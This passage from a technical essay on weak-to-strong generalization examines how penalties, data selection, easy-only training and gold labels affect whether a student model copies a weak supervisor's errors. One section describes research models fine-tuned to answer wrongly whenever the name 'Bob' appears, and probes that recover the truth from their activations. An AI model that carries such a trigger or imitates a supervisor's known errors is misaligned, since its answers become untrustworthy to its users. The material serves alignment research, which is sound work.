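Suppose the same 150 hard programs contain nested function calls, which take more steps to trace, instead of misleading names, and the supervisor again errs on 70% of them. Every figure the penalty uses is the same as before, so it removes the features that represent nested calls. This time the student needs the removed features, so it can only guess on these programs, and its accuracy on hard programs is 70%.

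That is still higher than the 50% it scored without a penalty, but the student's representation no longer contains the right answers for the nested calls. Before the penalty it did, and a small classifier trained with gold labels could have corrected the inverted answers and reached 90% across all the hard programs. After the penalty, no such classifier can do better than chance on the nested calls.

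A finer measure of difficulty doesn't solve the problem. If the developer gives programs with nested calls their own difficulty level, the penalty leaves the features in place. But the supervisor is wrong on most programs at that level, so the student goes back to inverting its answers there and scores 10%. Keeping difficulty in the representation helps only at levels where the supervisor is right more than half the time. A developer can't tell from the error statistics alone whether a feature is like the names or like the nested calls, and needs either knowledge of the task or an experiment that changes the feature.

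### Which independence to require

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have faced a similar choice. *Demographic parity* requires that a classifier's answers carry no information about a person's group. *Equalised odds* requires this only among people with the same true outcome. *Conditional demographic parity* requires it among people who match on a factor that the classifier is allowed to use, such as loan applicants with the same income.

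If the groups are again the inputs the supervisor got right and those it got wrong, the ordinary penalty corresponds to demographic parity, and the penalty within levels of difficulty corresponds to conditional demographic parity. The class-by-class erasure of E described earlier corresponds to equalised odds. The table shows which features each requirement allows in the example when each feature is considered on its own.

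| The representation must reveal nothing about E | Difficulty | Misleading names | Supervisor's label | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among all programs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Among programs of equal difficulty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Among programs with the same true answer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Among programs alike in both | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only the last requirement keeps difficulty and rules out copying. A student that traces the code would score 90% at both levels, whether or not it could compute the shallow rule.

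The requirement assumes that the student's own mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. If the student makes more tracing mistakes on programs that the supervisor mislabels, its answers predict E even among programs alike in difficulty and truth, and the penalty pushes against those answers. Such overlap is likely in practice, because language models share many mistakes even without copying.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out when to impose each kind of independence. They start from a test that people often apply by hand, which is to change something irrelevant in the input and see whether the prediction changes. A predictor that always passes is counterfactually invariant to the irrelevant attribute. Because a real dataset rarely contains both versions of an input, they looked for a consequence of invariance that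 a developer can measure in ordinary data. The consequence depends on how the data arose:

- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes a review to explain a star rating, the predictions must be independent of the attribute among inputs with the same label. This matches equalised odds.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and the attribute is linked to the label through a shared cause, the predictions must be independent of the attribute overall. This matches demographic parity.
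- If the text causes the label but the link comes from how someone selected the data, independence is again required only within each label, provided that the link is purely spurious.

The researchers tested this by adding a penalty to BERT's training loss that measures how far the model's outputs differ between groups. In one experiment, they attached a meaningless marker to common words in clothing reviews, so that the marker predicted the score. Penalising the difference within each label cut to 1.4% the share of predictions that flipped when the marker changed. Penalising the overall difference brought it down to 2.8% at best, and reaching good invariance that way greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

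The mismatch also did harm on natural data. When the task was to recognise clothing reviews, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives. On MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the cue was negation words. The within-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-off group of examples and slightly lowered average accuracy, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. Too strong a penalty made the model give the same answer to every input.

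For weak labels on programs, the text causes the label, since the supervisor reads the program before judging it. In this case, the theorem requires answers that are independent of the misleading names overall. It applies to the names but not to E, because a developer can rename variables but can't change whether the supervisor errs without changing the program or its correct answer. Penalising a specific cue also requires no gold labels, only a way to detect the cue.

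Veitch and colleagues' main caveat is that their theory assumes the part of the input unaffected by the attribute is statistically independent of it. If the two are entangled through a shared cause, the penalty removes more information than it should. Suppose misleading names occur in 150 of the 300 hard programs but only 70 of the 700 easy ones, perhaps because long programs tend to be both hard and badly named. Then 68% of the badly named programs are hard, against 19% of the rest, so a representation that reveals nothing about the names can't fully reveal difficulty. Requiring independence only among programs of equal difficulty avoids this, which is a reason to combine a named cue with a measure of difficulty.

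A student that satisfies an independence requirement may still use the cue. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that conditional independence does not limit how far a model can be from counterfactual invariance, and that invariance remains unlikely even when the independence holds. A student could treat badly named and well-named programs alike on average, yet change its answer on many individual programs when someone renames the variables. A more direct check is to rename the variables and count how many answers change, separately for easy and hard programs.

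## Can better data or labels make a penalty unnecessary?

A penalty on features that predict the supervisor's errors harms the student because the features needed for hard inputs appear mostly where the supervisor is wrong. A developer can weaken that link by choosing inputs or labels so that the student also sees those features with correct labels. The less those features predict the supervisor's errors, the less the penalty would remove them.

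### Inputs that contain both patterns

In Oh and colleagues' work, students learned hard patterns from inputs that also contained an easy pattern, because the supervisor labelled those inputs correctly. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, call such inputs overlap points and treat their share of a dataset, the overlap density, as a property that a developer can measure and increase. Both supervisor and student can use the easy pattern, but only the student can use the hard one. Easy-only and hard-only inputs contain just one of the two patterns.

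Suppose a program divides by a variable that is plainly zero and also has a loop that runs one step too far. The supervisor spots the division and labels the program buggy. The student also sees the loop, so the correct label can teach it that such loops are bugs. It can then find the same fault in a program with no obvious bug, where the supervisor can only guess. Shin and colleagues assume that the supervisor's labels on hard-only inputs are too noisy to teach the hard pattern, so how well the student learns it depends on the number of overlap points like this program, not on the size of the dataset.

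Overlap, where an input contains both an easy and the hard pattern, also weakens the entanglement between the supervisor's errors and hard inputs. In an invented set of 1,000 inputs, 300 contain the hard pattern. The supervisor errs on 5% of inputs that contain an easy pattern and on half of those that contain only the hard pattern.

| Overlap points among the 300 | Hard-only inputs | Error rate on the 300 | Bits the hard pattern reveals about E |
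|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 50% | 0.19 |
| 200 | 100 | 20% | 0.036 |
| 280 | 20 | 8% | 0.002 |

With 280 overlap points, the supervisor's error rate is 8% on inputs with the hard pattern and 5% on the rest. The pattern is then a very weak predictor of the supervisor's errors, so a penalty would put little pressure on the student to erase it.

The truth and the supervisor's label still conflict. Even if the penalty succeeds completely, the student loses at least H(E) bits of information about the two combined. This minimum is 0.69 bits with no overlap points and 0.32 bits with 280, so overlap roughly halves it but doesn't remove it.

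### Finding the overlap points

The supervisor and the student can both answer easy-only inputs and overlap points correctly, so accuracy doesn't separate the two groups. Shin and colleagues' algorithm uses two other signs:

1. Sort the inputs by the supervisor's confidence and find where the scores shift abruptly. Treat the inputs below that point as hard-only.
2. For each remaining input, measure how similar its representation is to that of the closest hard-only input. Sort these scores, find the abrupt shift again, and treat the inputs above it as overlap points.

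The second step works because overlap points share the hard pattern with hard-only inputs, while easy-only inputs don't. For normally distributed features, the researchers prove that overlap points are on average more similar to hard-only inputs than easy-only inputs are, by an amount that depends on how strong the hard pattern is. The guarantee weakens as the noise or the number of dimensions grows.

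The algorithm needs no gold labels, but it relies on the supervisor's confidence. If the supervisor is confidently wrong about a hard-only input, the first step misses that input, and the second may then count it as an overlap point with a wrong label. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common, since low confidence was a poor sign of difficulty on the problems a model failed.

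To test the idea, Shin and colleagues had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B on 19 language datasets. They trained only a linear classifier on the student's representations, and varied the share of detected overlap points in the training data from 0 to 100%. Accuracy generally rose with that share, but results varied by dataset. The student did worse than its supervisor when there were too few overlap points or detection was too noisy. It roughly matched the supervisor with a moderate number of overlap points, and with many it approached the accuracy of a student trained on gold labels. Discarding the other points doesn't help when a dataset has few overlap points, because hardly any training data remain.

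Those results are averages over whole test sets, but a synthetic experiment shows which inputs the gains came from. The researchers blanked out the hard features for the supervisor, then trained the student on 100 easy-only inputs, 100 hard-only inputs and a growing number of overlap points. The student improved most over its supervisor on hard-only test inputs. On easy-only inputs, the wrong labels at first pulled it below the supervisor, but it caught up as overlap points were added.

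A developer who can collect data from several sources can also look for the one with the most overlap. In each round, Shin and colleagues' method estimates each source's overlap density, adds a bonus for sources it has rarely sampled, and draws from the source with the highest total. With two sources at 90% and 10% overlap, this produced better students than random sampling did on two language datasets. They caution that the method won't always beat random sampling, for instance when overlap points are scarce in every source.

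### Training on easy inputs only

A developer could instead keep only the inputs that the supervisor labels reliably. The training labels then contain almost no errors, so there is little to penalise, but the student has to generalise to harder inputs without training on them. In OpenAI's chess tests, this helped on average, but the student did no better than the untrained model on the hardest puzzles.

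Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found more encouraging results on question answering. They define the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are for a model trained on easy or hard questions with gold labels, and "unsupervised" is for the model prompted without examples. The baseline is therefore the untrained student, whereas PGR's baseline is a weak supervisor.

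With Llama 2 70B, SGR was between 70% and 100% on questions about school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, and general knowledge, and on arithmetic word problems. The researchers measured difficulty in several ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. These measures correlated only weakly with one another, but accuracy fell as difficulty rose on each.

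In the main comparisons, these models were given at most ten examples in the prompt or 160 for fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and do not claim that they teach new skills. They also could not rule out that the test questions appeared in the pretraining data. An SGR of 70% can mean only a few more correct answers if training on hard data adds little accuracy.

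SGR was lower when the training questions were further below the test questions in difficulty. On a test of college science and mathematics, it was 74% with eighth-grade training questions and 57% with third-grade ones.

Hase and colleagues also tested noisy labels, mislabelling hard questions at twice the rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better accuracy on hard questions than training on hard ones did. The gap is much wider in the example of 1,000 programs, where the supervisor mislabels 5% of the easy programs and 40% of the hard ones.

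### Judging solutions instead of writing them

Judging a solution may carry over to hard problems better than producing one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge each step of solutions to level 1 to 3 problems from the MATH dataset, then used them to score solutions at every level. They sampled many solutions from a student and took a vote on the final answer, weighting each solution by its score. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on harder problems.

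They also used the reward models in reinforcement learning, which trains a student to produce solutions that score well. The table shows the percentage of 500 test problems that students with 7 billion parameters answered correctly. PRM800K and MetaMath are two sets of worked solutions.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K solutions, easy levels | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
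| The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath solutions, easy levels | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath solutions, all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

The best student trained with supervision on easy levels alone beat the one trained on solutions from all levels. But most of the improvement from reinforcement learning was on easy problems, where the gains were 17.2 and 9.7 points, compared with 2.7 and 1.1 points on hard ones. Slightly more than half of the test problems are hard, so a gain of 1.1 points there is about three problems.

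The approach did better on programming. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs written by a model with 34 billion parameters. This solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for the model's single most probable program.

### How far easy training reaches

Synthetic problems avoid the risk that models have memorised the test. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, generated arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles whose difficulty is known by construction, for example from the number of inference steps. They trained small and medium-sized models on easier problems and tested them on harder ones.

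Reinforcement learning with correct final answers as the reward often generalized well to problems harder than those in training, although accuracy fell as the problems got harder. After Llama 3.2 1B was trained this way on one type of arithmetic problem with one to five steps, its accuracy rose from 16% to 87% on six-step problems, from 5% to 60% on ten-step problems, and from 3% to 27% on problems with 11 or more steps. Fine-tuning on worked solutions was less reliable, and on two of the three problem types it sometimes left models worse on the harder levels than before training.

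The study mainly tested whether the order of training examples matters. Presenting easy problems before harder ones gave no consistent advantage over a random order, so careful sequencing is unlikely to help a student solve harder problems.

None of these experiments shows whether training on easy questions stops students from imitating a supervisor's mistakes. Correct labels alone can't favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The easy labels were also gold or close to it, so the students had no error-prone supervisor to imitate on the hard questions.

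### Probes trained on trusted cases

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to make such mistakes systematically when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations and checked whether the probes could find the right answer when the models gave Bob's wrong one.

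The best probe compared the activations for pairs of prompts that proposed opposite answers to the same question. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. For example, if a model's own answers had an AUC of 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.35 in untruthful ones, a probe that recovered 75% of the gap would have an AUC of 0.80.

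The model can represent both the truth and Bob's answer, and the probe reads out the truth without erasing anything. An error penalty would push the model to stop representing one of them.

Quirky models are a favourable case, though, because their fine-tuning included correct answers and a single word signalled when to give wrong ones. A student trained only on one weak supervisor's labels gets no such signal, so its representation may not separate the two answers as cleanly.

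### Wrong answers with mostly correct steps

Avoiding hard inputs also discards whatever the supervisor gets right about them. *Guiding Through Complexity* (He, Yin and Peng, 2024) compared two ways of teaching Llama 3 8B hard mathematics. One used full solutions to hard problems, many with wrong final answers. The other split the same problems into two or three easier subtasks each and used solutions to those. The researchers controlled the error rate by replacing correct solutions with incorrect ones.

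A student trained on full solutions, 90% of which had wrong final answers, outscored one trained on subtasks with only 10% wrong answers. The gap was about 11 points on MATH and 16.9 points on a set of Chinese college-entrance questions. On several tests, the student trained on those full solutions even outscored one trained on subtask solutions that were all correct.

A wrong final answer can follow mostly sound reasoning. He, Yin and Peng checked 60 incorrect solutions from each teacher model by hand and counted the illogical or irrelevant steps. They did not count a step as wrong merely because it used a wrong number from earlier. The table shows the results for students trained on a mix of subtask solutions and each teacher's full solutions. The subtask solutions were 90% correct, but at least 80% of the full solutions had wrong answers.

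| Teacher of the full solutions | Wrong steps | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.2% | 31.2% |
| Command R (March 2024) | 62.6% | 24.6% |

In a small sample, solutions to the hard problems averaged 13 steps, so a step error rate of 11.7% means one or two wrong steps per solution. With Command R as the teacher, full solutions without subtasks did worse than subtask solutions on four of the five tests. The teachers also differ in other ways, such as writing style, so step errors may not account for the whole difference.

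This helps reconcile the result with Hase and colleagues' preference for easy data. A wrong label on a multiple-choice question teaches nothing correct, whereas a long solution with a wrong final answer can contain a dozen correct steps. A penalty based on final answers would count nine in ten of these solutions as errors and so push the student away from features of mostly correct reasoning.

The teachers were weak only in that they failed most of the hard problems. GPT-4o-mini is better at mathematics than Llama 3 8B, so the experiment doesn't show that a less capable supervisor's steps would be good enough. The student had also already trained on elementary mathematics and the easier levels of MATH, so it may have had less to learn from subtasks.

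### Spending on a few gold labels

A developer who can afford some gold labels has to decide how many to buy and where to use them. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied the first decision in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They assumed that a gold label costs $1 and a weak label $0.10, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, then on gold labels for different inputs. The table gives the best accuracy they found at each budget, averaged over three language tasks.

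| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Weak labels alone work best on a small budget, gold labels alone work best on a large one, and a mixture beats either in between. At $257, a 90% share of weak labels means roughly 1,200 weak and 135 gold labels. Larger models seemed to need fewer gold labels, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general-knowledge test after fine-tuning on only ten. Adding the confidence loss to the weak-label stage did not help.

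Mallen and Belrose mostly chose at random which inputs got gold labels, but in one variant they chose the inputs on which the student was least confident after weak training. With a $257 budget, this variant scored 79%, against 77% for random choice, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. It made no difference at the other budgets. They don't report accuracy by difficulty.

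Assigning gold labels to hard inputs should weaken entanglement more than assigning them at random. In the example of 1,000 programs, gold labels would correct about 40 supervisor errors if given to 100 hard programs, but only about five if given to 100 easy ones. The mutual information between difficulty and the remaining errors would fall from 0.13 to 0.06 bits with the labels on hard programs, and rise slightly to 0.14 with them on easy programs.

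The student's uncertainty is only a rough guide to where those labels should go, because a student that has learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes will be confident on the inputs where it most needs correcting. Gold labels for hard inputs also have to come from someone who can solve them, and there may be no such person for the tasks that motivate this research.

### Hidden evidence, several supervisors and tagged labels

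Three other changes to the data would leave the student's features intact, although the experiments above don't test them.

**Hiding the supervisor's evidence.** A developer could strip each program of the familiar signs the supervisor relies on. The student then can't compute the supervisor's answer and has to fit the labels by tracing the code, so it keeps using the features that mark a program as hard. This is safe only if the hidden signs aren't part of what makes a program correct or buggy.

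**Using several supervisors.** A majority vote of three independent supervisors would cut errors on easy programs from 5% to 0.7%, but on hard programs only from 40% to 35%. A student trained on the votes without a penalty would still represent difficulty. That representation would be more exposed to removal by an error penalty than before, because difficulty would carry 0.18 bits of information about the remaining errors, up from 0.13.

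Developers could tag each label with the supervisor that produced it. The student could then tie a supervisor's particular mistakes to its tag, as the quirky models tied theirs to "Bob", without changing how it reads the program, so its difficulty features would survive. At test time, the developer would ask for the answer under the most reliable supervisor's tag. If that supervisor labelled only easy programs, the student's answers on hard ones would again depend on how well training on easy programs generalizes.
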